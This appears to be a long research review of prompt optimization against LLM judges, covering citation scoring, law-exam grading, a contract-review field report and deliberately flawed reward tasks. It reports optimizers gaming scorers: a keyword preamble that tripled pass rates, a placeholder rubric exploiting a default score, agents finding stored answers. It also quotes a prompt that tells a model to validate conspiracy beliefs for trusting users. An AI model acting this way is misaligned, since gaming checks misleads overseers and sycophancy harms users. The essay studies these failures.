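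*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares experts' rankings of research reports on computer science questions with a model's scores. The score for whether citations supported their claims matched the experts' preferences in 42.3% of pairs, and in 59.0% of pairs where two experts agreed with each other. These percentages count ties as a possible outcome, so 50% is not the right baseline. The experts themselves agreed on only 55.0% of pairs. Good citations seem to be one of several things they valued.

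Reader preferences aren't a perfect standard either. In *Search Arena* (2025), users comparing search-based AI systems favored answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones. A scorer that checks the source is stricter than these users on a point that matters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations from a wider range of sources. In a smaller dataset, people also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, which gives some support for scoring the numbering.

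The formula doesn't measure how completely a report covers the subject, how readable it is, or what share of its claims have citations. Because the citation scores are averages over the citations present, an agent could raise them by leaving its shakiest claims uncited. Nothing suggests that this agent did so, but the score wouldn't show it if it had.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates errors in judging from gaps in the criteria. When a weak judge scored the medical training, a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited items at first and 65% later. With a stronger training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Better judging reduced this gaming but couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. In the research-agent experiment, a "weak" scorer was mostly one that returned less information, and the judge models were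 the same in every setting. That experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a more accurate judge would have affected gaming.

### Checks on the judges

Lumer and colleagues checked whether the judges were applying the citation criteria properly. One author labeled 48 claims and their citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The comparison covered 45 labels for each criterion. The factual support judge agreed with the author on 80.0% of them and was too lenient in seven of the nine disagreements, usually because the source was about the right subject but didn't support the claim. The relevance judge agreed on 77.8% and was too strict in all ten disagreements.

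A larger benchmark found errors in the same directions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges against human-reviewed labels on 624 claims and citations from a long report with deliberate errors. GPT-5-mini, which scored relevance for the research agent, did best on that criterion but was still too strict. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored factual support, passed more citations than were labeled as supported. It ranked sixth of eight in accuracy, though the differences between judges on factual support were within the margin of error.

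The leniency matters here only if the new prompt produces more of the citations the judge wrongly accepts. Checking this would require measuring the judge's error rate separately for each prompt's reports, and 45 labels are too few for that.

The second check used Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company. It agreed with the author on 91.1% of the relevance labels and 80.0% of the factual support labels. On 12 test tasks, the optimized prompt gained 0.129 under this judge and 0.069 under the original judges. This slightly eases the concern that GPT-5.5 wrote prompts to suit other OpenAI models. However, with so few tasks, even a gain of 0.129 could be due to chance.

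Both checks kept the same criteria, so they can't show whether relevance and factual support are the right things to score. They also covered only the main optimized prompt. Comparing readers' opinions of reports from the itemized and single-number prompts would test the claim about gaming more directly.

### What remains without the answers

If the answer key did nothing, the rest of the prompt should explain the gain. Lumer and colleagues made a version of the winning prompt without the key or two citation examples that contained answers, leaving only general rules. On 100 test tasks, the original prompt scored 0.684, this version 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767.

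The recipe recovered 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, or about 57%. This estimate is very rough, since the confidence interval for the recipe's gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106. The recipe might have contributed nothing or the entire improvement. The remaining 0.036 could also be chance, or the two deleted examples might have helped the agent format its citations.

Lumer and colleagues call the recipe handwritten and suggest that a person could get most of the benefit without running an optimizer. But they made it by deleting text from the optimizer's prompt. Their recipe shows that the useful content fits into a few understandable rules, but not that anyone would have chosen those rules without the search.

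Each of the rules corresponds to part of the scoring formula, and most would also be useful to someone who had never seen it:

| Rule | Part of the score | Likely value to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Put the answer first | Answer check | Usually helpful, but can encourage overconfidence |
| Attach one claim to each citation | Factual support | Makes claims easier to check |
| Check that the page supports the claim | Relevance and factual support | High |
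| Cite only pages in the collection | Links | Depends on where the agent is used |
| Number citations in order | Numbering | Small, and the agent already did this |

The rule about checking the page is the best evidence that the optimizer learned something about the task, because it would be good advice under almost any scorer that rewarded accuracy. The rule about the collection is more specific to this scoring setup. It prevents the agent from citing addresses it can't have looked up, but an agent with access to the whole web wouldn't need it.

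Putting the answer first had a drawback. Most of the largest losses on individual tasks came from reports that no longer passed the answer check, and sometimes the new prompt had made the agent commit to a wrong answer where the original agent had hedged. Across 200 test tasks, 12 reports went from failing the check to passing it, and 6 went from passing to failing. The formula has no separate reward for expressing justified doubt, so optimizing for it did little to preserve that doubt.

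The rule about one claim per citation can raise the score without improving the evidence. Suppose the agent writes that a company opened a factory in May and hired 400 people, and cites an article that confirms only the opening date. The factual support judge should give this citation 0, because part of the sentence has no support. If the agent splits the sentence in two and cites the same article after each half, the citations get 1 and 0, so the average rises to 0.5 with the same claims and source.

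Readers may still prefer the split version because they can more easily see which claim to doubt. But part of the rise in factual support from 0.527 to 0.622 could come from smaller claims rather than better sources. Someone could measure this by breaking the reports from both prompts into individual facts and counting how many the sources support.

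## Law exam answers optimized against a lenient and a strict judge

Lumer and colleagues tried a second judge on only 12 tasks. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two judges on 2,541 law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They optimized some prompts with feedback from a lenient judge and others with feedback from a strict one, then had each judge grade both sets. If a prompt mainly suits the judge whose feedback was used to optimize it, its gain should be smaller under the other judge.

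### The exams and the judges

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni et al., 2025) contains 2,841 open-ended questions from law exams at the University of Zurich, each with a professor's reference answer. The questions are in German or English and cover many areas of law. Elganayni and colleagues used 60 of them, one per course, to generate critiques, another 240 to choose between prompts, and the remaining 2,541 for testing.

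The models tested were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The optimizer was ProTeGi, and in each run the same model answered the questions, wrote the critiques and rewrote the prompt. Each run had six rounds and kept only the best prompt after each one. Every combination of model and judge had one run, and all runs used the same random seed.

ProTeGi normally bases its critiques on wrong answers, but these judges scored answers between 0 and 1 instead of marking them right or wrong. Elganayni and colleagues therefore drew critiques from answers that scored lower than the starting prompt's answers to the same questions. This directs the critic to problems that an edit may have caused. If the model has always answered a question badly, its answer gets no critique unless the score falls further.

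Qwen3-32B was the lenient judge and DeepSeek-V3 the strict one. In Fan and colleagues' results, Qwen3-32B gave all 36 models higher average scores than DeepSeek-V3 did. But DeepSeek-V3 may still be lenient by lawyers' standards. Its scores averaged about 52 out of 100, the same as GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o scored a sample of answers 1.19 points out of 10 higher than three lawyers did.

### What the judges' comments contain

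Both judges used the grading instructions from LEXam. Each judge read the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It then explained how the model's answer departed from the reference, gave constructive feedback "in the style of a university professor," and assigned a score.

Fan and colleagues print one such judgment. The question was whether a Swiss statute on international cases governs an arbitration clause. The model relied on Article 193, and the judge scored the answer 0.2. The judge's feedback named Article 176 as the right provision and recommended a three-step outline: the seat of the arbitration, where the parties live, and any exclusion. The reference answer has the same three headings in the same order. A critic that receives this feedback learns the answer to the question as well as how the judge assigns points.

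Elganayni and colleagues say the critiques are based on the judges' feedback, but they don't print the critic's instructions, so it is unclear whether the critic received all of the judge's text or only part of it. Some information about the scoring also came from outside the judges. Two of the final prompts contain the name LEXam, which appears in neither the starting prompt nor the judges' instructions, so it probably came from the instructions to the critic or the rewriter.

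### Gains under each judge

The table shows how many points each optimized prompt gained over the starting prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model answering | Strict judge grading: strict-judge prompt | Strict judge grading: lenient-judge prompt | Lenient judge grading: lenient-judge prompt | Lenient judge grading: strict-judge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +7.17 | +5.45 | +2.31 |
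| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +3.50 | +4.20 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.92 | +6.51 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +12.06 | +6.74 | +5.77 |

Every prompt raised the score under both judges. When the lenient judge graded, prompts optimized against the strict judge achieved 42%, 24%, 49% and 86% of the gain from optimizing against the lenient judge, depending on the model. When the strict judge graded, prompts optimized against the lenient judge scored higher than those optimized against the strict judge for three of the four models.

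Elganayni and colleagues emphasize that prompts optimized against the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than prompts optimized against the strict judge gained under the lenient one. This compares gains on two different scales. The strict judge gave the starting prompt lower scores, which left more room to improve. When each gain is divided by the room available, the lenient-judge prompts still gain more, but only slightly for gpt-oss-120b (10.6% against 9.0%). The strict judge's scores are also more spread out. With the starting prompt, replacing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b added 16.65 points under the strict judge and 12.26 under the lenient one, so the same improvement in an answer may earn more points from the strict judge.

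Comparing prompts under the same judge avoids this problem, and the lenient-judge prompts won seven of those eight comparisons.

### Prohibitions and permissions in the prompts

Elganayni and colleagues explain the results by the kind of comment each judge makes. They say that the strict judge mostly criticized things an answer should have left out, which led to prohibitions, while the lenient judge criticized omissions, which led to flexible structures. The eight final prompts partly fit this description:

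| Model | Strict-judge prompt | Lenient-judge prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Mostly general advice, such as not inventing sources | Sorts questions into three types, with a structure for each |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sorts questions into two types, sets rules for sources, and requires a four-part answer | Offers a six-part structure and lets the model skip parts it doesn't need |
| Qwen3-32B | Excludes facts and laws that the question doesn't mention, and includes a tax rule for partnerships | Explains concepts before statutes, but also names particular fields such as copyright |
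| Qwen3-235B | Bans legal arguments that the facts don't suggest, with an example from criminal law | Fits the structure to the question, but also bans unnecessary elaboration |

The contrast is clearest between the strict-judge prompts for the Qwen models and the lenient-judge prompts for the gpt-oss models. Under the strict-judge prompt for Qwen3-32B, the model must "Exclude unmentioned factual elements" and treat certain tax rules as "unambiguous tax anchors for Kollektivgesellschaften" (general partnerships). Under the lenient-judge prompt for gpt-oss-20b, the model in some cases "may omit Swiss legal citations unless the question asks for them."

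Some of the prohibitions may come from the grading instructions rather than from how lenient or strict the judge is. Both judges were instructed to penalize material that was not in the reference answer unless they were certain it was correct and relevant. The lawyers who graded answers for Fan and colleagues had a more generous rule, which was not to penalize legally sound additions. A prompt that discourages additions therefore fits the judges' instructions better than the lawyers'.

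One of the case-specific rules is also wrong. The strict-judge prompt for Qwen3-235B cites "defamation under Art. 303 StGB" as an example, but that article of the Swiss criminal code covers false accusations, and defamation is in Article 173. The prompt still gained almost six points under each judge. A wrong example about one offense would affect very few test questions.

The same training material sometimes led to narrow advice in one run and broader advice in another. The strict-judge prompt for Qwen3-32B includes an instruction to apply a framework of current state, goal definition and norm concept. Elganayni and colleagues call this made-up methodology, but it resembles the steps in drafting a law, and LEXam includes a course on legislative drafting. The lenient-judge prompt for Qwen3-235B includes a similar sequence of problem, goal, norm and drafting, but only as one of several frameworks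 that might suit a question. This advice is better, but a larger model wrote it, so the difference may not be due to the judge.

### Whether strict feedback caused overfitting

Elganayni and colleagues conclude that restrictive feedback leads to overfitting to one judge, but they don't separate this from overfitting to the training questions. A rule about partnership taxes overfits to the training questions, and should be of little use on new questions under any judge. A prompt that overfits to a judge should do especially well under that judge.

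The prompts show little sign of overfitting to the judge used to optimize them. Across the table, the average gain is 4.97 points when the same judge guided the optimization and graded the test, and 4.87 when the judges differed. On average, prompts for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B did better with the judge used to optimize them, while prompts for the other two models did worse. The simplest interpretation is that prompts optimized with the lenient judge were better by both judges' standards.

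The wording of the prompts doesn't predict how well they transfer, either. The strict-judge prompt for Qwen3-235B contains several prohibitions and the criminal-law example, yet it achieved 86% of the direct gain under the lenient judge. The strict-judge prompt for gpt-oss-20b is mostly general advice and achieved 42%. The largest gain in the experiment, 12.06 points, came from a prompt with the instruction to "Refrain from unnecessary elaboration, comparative law, or academic commentary."

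Chance could account for some of the differences. The standard errors, about half a point per score, reflect the limited number of test questions but not the variation between optimizer runs. As a rough guide to that variation, *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) ran a different text optimizer three times and found an average gain of 3.27 points with a standard deviation of 0.78. If the law prompts varied as much, the strict-grading results for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, where the two prompts are less than a point apart, could easily reverse. The other two models' differences of four and six points would be much harder to explain by chance.

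For all four models, the prompt optimized against the lenient judge has the higher average score across the two graders. If the choice of judge made no difference, the same judge's prompt would score higher for all four models one time in eight. This is moderate evidence that Qwen3-32B, the lenient judge, was the better source of feedback. It doesn't show that leniency was the reason, because the two judges are different models and Qwen3-32B may have written more useful comments. A better test would use one model as both judges, instructed to grade strictly in one case and generously in the other.

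Each judge supplied both the comments and the scores that decided which prompt to keep, and there were no score-only runs, so the experiment can't show whether the comments or the scores mattered more. A follow-up experiment could separate their effects by giving the critic one judge's comments and selecting prompts with the other judge's scores.

Elganayni and colleagues also ran one optimization with an ensemble, which takes the lowest score from any of its judges. With Qwen3-32B answering, the optimized prompt gained 0.79 points under the ensemble and 0.99 under the lenient judge, but lost 0.78 under the strict judge. They attribute this to conflicting comments, since one judge objects to omissions and the other to additions. This is plausible, and *When Gradients Collide* found that critiques became vaguer when they had to cover several criteria at once. But in that study one model critiqued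 several criteria, while here different judges applied the same criteria. Taking the lowest score also makes the ensemble stricter than either judge, so strictness could explain the result equally well. The result could also come from a single unlucky search.

### What agreement between the judges can show

If a prompt raises scores under both judges, it is unlikely to be exploiting a quirk of just one of them. The gain is weaker evidence that the prompt produces better legal answers, because both judges had the same instructions and reference answers. Both would reward answers that match the professor's outline more closely, even if a different line of argument were equally sound.

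Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51. Both figures fit the formula

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. At these correlations, two judges would be equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.7 independent judges. Neither estimate comes from law exams, where sharing a reference answer could raise or lower the correlation between the judges' errors.

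Neither judge is a proven substitute for a lawyer. Fan and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores on 50 answers came closer to the average of two lawyers' scores than a third lawyer's scores did. DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well as the third lawyer in 57.3% of comparisons and Qwen3-32B in 52.7%, but neither passed the test. Giving every answer 3 out of 10 would have done so in 50.7%. Taking the lowest score from these two judges and GPT-4o did pass, which suggests that the two judges failed largely because they scored too generously. Scoring every answer too high by the same amount wouldn't change which prompts rank highest, so a judge that fails this test could still give useful feedback.

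Judges can also agree because neither checks something that users want. The starting prompt told the model to answer in the language of the question. The lenient-judge prompt for gpt-oss-20b instead says "Write in German," although many of the questions are in English. If the model followed that instruction, a student who asked in English would get a German answer. The judges' instructions don't mention language, and this prompt gained 5.45 points under one judge and 7.17 under the other.

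Elganayni and colleagues looked for better legal reasoning by reading the answers to the ten questions with the largest score gains. They found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the starting prompt had kept the model from considering the right body of law, and the new prompt removed that restriction, which is a real improvement. But choosing the largest gains favors questions on which the starting prompt did unusually badly. All the improved answers were also longer, and a longer answer is more likely to cover the points in the reference.

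No lawyer graded the optimized answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. A blind comparison would have to be fairly large, because most of the gains from optimization are equivalent to between 0.3 and 0.7 points out of 10, and lawyers' grades can vary by more than that. When three lawyers graded answers for Fan and colleagues, any two of them differed by an average of 1.95 points. Each lawyer spent about ten hours grading 50 answers.

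## Contract-review prompts that learned the judge's vocabulary

Elganayni and colleagues were able to have a second judge regrade every law exam answer. A company that optimizes prompts for its own product often has only one judge, and it may not notice when a prompt starts to suit that judge better than the task. Wahi's field report, published in September 2026, describes months of automated prompt optimization in production for contract analysis, compliance review and code quality. In one incident, the optimizer added a judge's favored terms to a prompt and the score more than tripled, but the model became no more precise at finding defects. Wahi writes that nothing in the history of edits had pointed to these terms. If the optimizer found them from scores alone, withholding critiques would not have prevented the problem.

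### How the system proposes and accepts edits

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four roles:

| Role | Job | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Diagnoses why cases failed | Sees only the text that the orchestrator passes to it |
| Rewriter (Wahi's "Optimizer") | Drafts edits to the prompt | Cannot apply them |
| Teacher | Grades the drafted edits | Cannot change the prompt or run tests |
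| Orchestrator | Runs the tests, applies edits and undoes harmful ones | Leaves the review of an edit's wording to the teacher |

Before the teacher reviews an edit, the orchestrator checks that it stays within limits on new examples and changed instructions, doesn't tell the agent to use tools, and leaves the output format intact. The teacher can't override a rejection at this stage. If the teacher approves the edit, the orchestrator applies it, reruns the test cases, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen. The agents under test no longer have file access because some found stored answers in earlier runs.

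Written feedback accounts for very little of this process's token use. In a run with 100 test cases, the critic, rewriter and teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million.

### A fixed preamble in every explanation

The contract-review agent flags defective clauses and explains what is wrong with them. A judge compares each explanation with a reference rationale and passes or fails it. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The rewriter changed the prompt so that the agent began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision, the share of its flagged defects that were real, did not change.

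Wahi concludes that the entire gain was camouflage. Unchanged precision can't establish that, because an agent could explain the same defects better without finding different ones. The preamble is better evidence, because text that is identical in every explanation gives no information about what is wrong with a particular clause.

However, some of the explanations that failed before the edit were probably sound. In another case from the field report, the agent and the reference agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control the revenue, while the reference's was that the document was the wrong type of contract. The judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. If many failures were like this one, the original 23.1% was too low, and the preamble may have brought the pass rate closer to the true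 share of sound explanations. But it would have done so by supplying the phrases the judge looked for, which would help unsound explanations pass too.

The two pass rates probably cover different numbers of cases, because a single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both (15 passes before the edit and 52 after), and most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20. The judge may have graded explanations only for defects that the agent found, so the rates could be 3 of 13 and 12 of 15. An increase of that size would still be hard to attribute to chance. With so few cases, though, a steady precision figure rules out only a large change in precision.

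### What the critic could have seen

The rewriter could have learned about the judge's preference from the history of edits or from another source. Elsewhere in the field report, Wahi writes that the rewriter "observed" the weight the judge gave to certain keywords. The two statements are compatible if the evidence was in the cases themselves.

PROCTOR's rules let the critic and rewriter see training material but not the inputs, expected answers or agent transcripts of held-out test cases. Under these rules, a critic could compare a failed explanation with its reference rationale and identify the missing terms. In the revenue-target case, it could accurately report that the agent never mentioned the type of contract, and an obvious edit would be to ask for those words. The critic could therefore pass on the judge's preference without identifying it as one, even if it never saw the judge's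 comments.

These rules may also be newer than the incident, since Wahi developed the system in response to failures like this one. The account doesn't include what the critic had read, so we can't tell from it whether a critique revealed the preference.

Another incident shows that selection can exploit a scorer without any disclosure. In an early attempt to improve a judge of code quality, the rewriter replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's resulting output and silently entered a 3 out of 5 for every item. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. No critique could have recommended this, because nobody had thought of the program's default as part of the scoring. A person found the problem only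 in a later audit.

A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues built known biases into a judge and trained the small model Qwen3-4B on scores that included a hidden bonus for particular words. The model received no comments, yet it learned to use the words on both datasets. The exploit was established after 116 training steps on instruction following and 91 on medical questions. On a separate test of instruction following, this model scored 27.3, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3.

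The model learned hidden preferences sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. Legal terms probably qualify, since correct explanations of contract defects often use them. But the experiment changed the model's weights and scored a great many outputs. Wahi's runs had about five rounds each, and five pass rates contain far too little information to specify a list of terms. The words must have come from somewhere else, such as the reference rationales, the judge's comments, the existing prompt, or the rewriter's own knowledge of contracts. Most plausibly, some text supplied the vocabulary and the score led the system to keep it.

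Removing the judge's comments might then have made little difference, because the reference rationales contain much of the same vocabulary. Removing the rationales too would leave the critic with much less to diagnose.

The alternative is to correct the judge. Wahi tried this with the code-quality judge, comparing its scores with reference scores for 54 code repositories. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, including tighter definitions and caps for known defects, never raised exact agreement above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five repositories over the previous round but only three over the start. A model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, after calibration against human ones. Wahi later cautioned that the result doesn't show rubric changes are generally useless.

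### Correct rules deleted because of a wrong label

In a third incident, the judge applied its instructions properly but the reference answer was wrong. The program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels marked a contract compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's written comment described a violation. As a result, a contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses was labeled compliant.

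The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted the report as a false alarm. The diagnosis then wrongly identified the report as the fault to fix, and the resulting edit removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. Agreement with the labels improved, but the agent got worse at compliance review.

This is a clearer case of harm from wrong feedback than any that Melcer and colleagues found when they gave a critic wrong answers to puzzles and science questions. A wrong answer to a science question seldom corresponds to one line of the prompt, but the wrong feedback here matched a specific set of rules in the prompt, so the diagnosis led directly to their deletion.

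Score-only feedback would have rewarded the same deletion, since the prompt agreed better with the labels without those rules. But the rewriter would have had to try removing those particular rules, out of the many in a compliance-review prompt. The critique probably made the damage faster and more likely, but it also left a record that people could check. A tax specialist who read that the agent was wrong to report missing tax clauses would have had good reason to question the label, whereas a lower pass rate would not have revealed the problem.

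### The teacher's objections

The teacher is another language model whose preferences the rewriter can learn. It grades edits on whether they generalize, fit the prompt's structure, are concise, and give instructions the agent can follow. If it rejects an edit, the rewriter can revise it, for up to three attempts in total. The rewriter keeps the conversation between attempts, so it can see all the earlier objections.

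Wahi points out that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better tailored to the teacher. The limit on attempts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The field report describes drift toward the teacher's preferences as a risk but gives no example. In the 100-case run, the teacher accepted the first draft, so no objections accumulated.

The teacher approved some bad edits. Over about 50 rounds on ten test suites, PROCTOR's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these were edits the teacher had approved that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the nine-case suite that started at 88.9%, this would be a fall from eight passes to three. The teacher sees the text of an edit but not how the agent will behave under it, so even a teacher with no exploitable preferences would miss some of these failures.

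What the teacher sees may also affect its judgment. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a model rates the risk that an edit overfits. The developers show the model the edit and a diagnosis but withhold the failed tasks. They argue that once a model has seen a real failure, it can find a principle to justify any edit that addresses the failure, and ends up accepting everything. PROCTOR's teacher needs the training cases for one of its jobs, checking for passages of about ten or more words copied from them. A simple text comparison could do that job without showing the cases to the model that judges the edit.

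PROCTOR has further rules against memorization. An example in the prompt must use placeholders for names and dates, reconstruct a general pattern instead of quoting a case, and state the principle behind it. The teacher also checks where a rule came from. A limit on contract length is acceptable if it comes from a published standard, but a limit with the same wording is not acceptable if the rewriter inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed it.

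These safeguards mainly guard against answer leakage. The preamble didn't need to copy any training case, could fit into a single edit, and would keep working on new contracts as long as the same judge graded them. A teacher model might flag the preamble because it doesn't address the clause under review, but PROCTOR would then be relying on one language model to detect another's weakness.

Withholding a rule from the rewriter can also be wasteful. PROCTOR's shared instructions allowed four changed instructions and three new examples per round, but the automatic check rejected anything above two changed instructions or one new example. At least some rejected edits were therefore within the limits the rewriter had been given. Telling it the real limits would have done no harm, because Wahi wanted it to stay within them. However, Wahi doesn't publish the list of forbidden phrases used to check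 for instructions to use tools, because the list would also show how to get around that check.

### Full detail on training cases and one number for the rest

PROCTOR's main restriction on feedback applies to held-out cases. The orchestrator tests the original prompt on the whole suite, then divides the cases once into a training set and a held-out set with similar pass rates. The critic and rewriter can study the training cases in detail, but after each round the orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases, not which ones failed or why. Wahi uses this figure to watch for overfitting and doesn't optimize for it.

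The rewriter can't copy held-out answers into the prompt because it never receives them. The critic still has all the information needed to diagnose failures in training, so the split has fairly little downside as a safeguard, but it requires enough cases to divide. PROCTOR holds out no cases from suites with fewer than 20, which include most of Wahi's. Many of the remaining suites had held-out sets of four to eight cases, so each case was worth at least 12 points.

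The best result comes from the 100-case suite, with 81 cases for training and 19 held out. One optimization pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, and calls this the only result in the field report that supports a claim about generalization.

The percentages correspond to net gains of nine training cases and two held-out cases. A net gain of one held-out case would have been 5.3 points, and a gain of three would have been 15.8. Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by at most one case, so a gain of two is encouraging. But even if no held-out case got worse, when two cases change, both will improve by chance alone one time in four.

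Gains on sets this small can be similar or very different. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports one run in which two rounds of prompt optimization raised accuracy by 15 points on the 20 examples that the optimizer searched for failures and by 31.6 points on 19 validation examples. In another run, on a different benchmark, the corresponding gains were 13.8 and 13.3 points.

The smaller suites, which had no held-out cases, are even less informative. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran three optimizers that kept whichever candidate instructions scored best on at most 30 tasks. On separate test tasks, the selected instructions raised the success rate by an average of only 0.1 points over the originals. In a simulation, selecting among candidates identical to the original produced apparent gains as large as those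 the optimizers had reported. Selection alone could easily produce a modest improvement on one of Wahi's suites of 9 or 17 cases, but not a jump from 23.1% to 80.0%.

The field report has other limits as evidence. It has one author, each pass rate comes from a single run, and every model belongs to the same proprietary family. The systems are internal, so nobody else can rerun them. Wahi recorded the failures while working on other goals, so their number is weak evidence of how common they are. Wahi also acknowledges that they don't come from a controlled comparison. No run repeated the contract-review optimization with the critiques removed, or with the reference rationales hidden from the critic.

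Even a much larger held-out set would not have exposed the preamble, because the same judge graded both sets. Precision was a better warning sign because it depended on whether the flagged defects were real, not on how the explanations were worded.

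## Prompts optimized on deliberately flawed rewards

Wahi discovered the contract judge's weakness only after a prompt had exploited it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) started with known weaknesses. They ran GEPA on three tasks whose scorers reward a particular kind of bad behavior, which let them measure how often the model exploited the scorer and how well it did the real task. They also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. Optimized prompts that led to frequent exploitation usually described the exploit in plain English.

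### Three tasks and their flaws

| Task | Intended behavior | Rewarded behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions correctly | Pick the hinted answer, which is wrong, if there is a hint, and otherwise answer correctly |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond honestly to mistaken or speculative ideas | Agree with users who trust AI uncritically, and correct skeptical users |
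| Word Chain | Link words through familiar phrases and assess the links candidly | Build a chain and insist that every link is sound |

MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, and half of the questions in this version had a misleading hint. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right when it ignores hints, and the scorer gives one point for the hinted answer on questions with a hint and for the correct answer on the rest. If none of the model's mistakes match a hint, ignoring the hints earns an average reward of 0.4 with 80% accuracy. Following every hint earns 0.9 with 40% accuracy. In Wahi's framework, the gap between proxy and intended reward rises from −0.4 to 0.5.

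In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users bring their theories to the model along with "memories" of past conversations, which show whether the user tends to follow AI advice without question or check it first. The task imitates how training on user feedback can teach a model to flatter people.

In Word Chain, the model writes sequences such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, linked by "rock and roll" and "roll the dice." It must also critique its own links. A judge reads the chain and the critique, and may reject a link if the model admits a weakness in it. The other two rewards explicitly favor bad behavior, but here hiding weaknesses can raise the reward because the judge is easily swayed.

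### What the rewriter received

In all three tasks, the rewriter saw training examples, the model's responses and the reward for each response. Biddulph and Carroll list no critiques or judge's explanations among these inputs, although Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA to use such text when a scorer produces it. The experiment therefore shows how much a rewriter can learn about a scorer's criteria without being given a description of them, but it doesn't test what critiques add.

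One number per response can reveal much more than one number per prompt. Suppose that half of the users in Targeted Sycophancy are trusting, and that the rewards look like this (the figures are invented):

| User | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Skeptical | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Prompts that make the model agree with everyone or disagree with everyone both earn an average reward of 0.5. These averages alone give an optimizer no evidence that the user's history matters. A rewriter that reads individual responses alongside their rewards and the users' memories can identify the pattern after a few examples.

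In some runs, the rewriter also received responses from a "teacher," a model that had learned the task through reinforcement learning. These responses improved GEPA's results even when they left out the teacher's reasoning. They give the rewriter direct examples of what the scorer rewards, although they are not critiques.

The Targeted Sycophancy prompt that Biddulph and Carroll print probably came from a run with a teacher, because it begins with the goal of achieving "Expert" performance and describes the features of "the Expert style." If so, it isn't a clean example of what scores alone can reveal.

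### An exploit written as a procedure

The printed prompt instructs the model to read the user's memories, sort the user into one of two types, and respond accordingly. This is a condensed excerpt:

| | The Skeptic | The Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the memories | Consults professionals, cross-checks facts | Acts "without review," relies on "blind trust" |
| "Reality" | "Science/Materialism" | "Conspiracy/Magic" |
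| Stance | "DEBUNK" | "VALIDATE" |
| Advice | "Seek therapy" | "Use encryption/shielding" |

This procedure does not depend on whether the user's idea is true. For a believer, the model must take the position that "The user's suspicion is objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech." In the prompt's sample replies, the model tells a skeptic who worries about being tracked by tiles that there is no evidence for it, but gives a believer with a similar worry advice on signal-blocking pouches. The sorting rule helps only if the scorer rewards agreeing with trusting users, and would lower the score if the scorer checked facts.

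The optimized prompts also reflected a smaller criterion in the reward function, which required responses to skeptical users to "suggest talking to a human." The prompts often included an instruction to direct these users to mental health professionals. The rewriter's instruction was close to the criterion but narrower. Suggesting that a user ask an electrician about a strange noise in the wall would also involve talking to a human, and would probably be more useful.

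Much of the full prompt, such as its rules about bold type, greetings and section headings, has nothing to do with the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic way to shorten prompts by removing instructions that don't contribute to the reward. The shortened version keeps the two types of user and the two opposite responses, so the exploit is much easier to see. But because the reward is flawed, this method could also remove an instruction that helps users without raising the score.

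### Prompts compared with models' reasoning

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA with reinforcement learning by looking at models that exploited the scorer at similar rates. They checked whether GEPA's optimized prompt described the exploit, and whether the model trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

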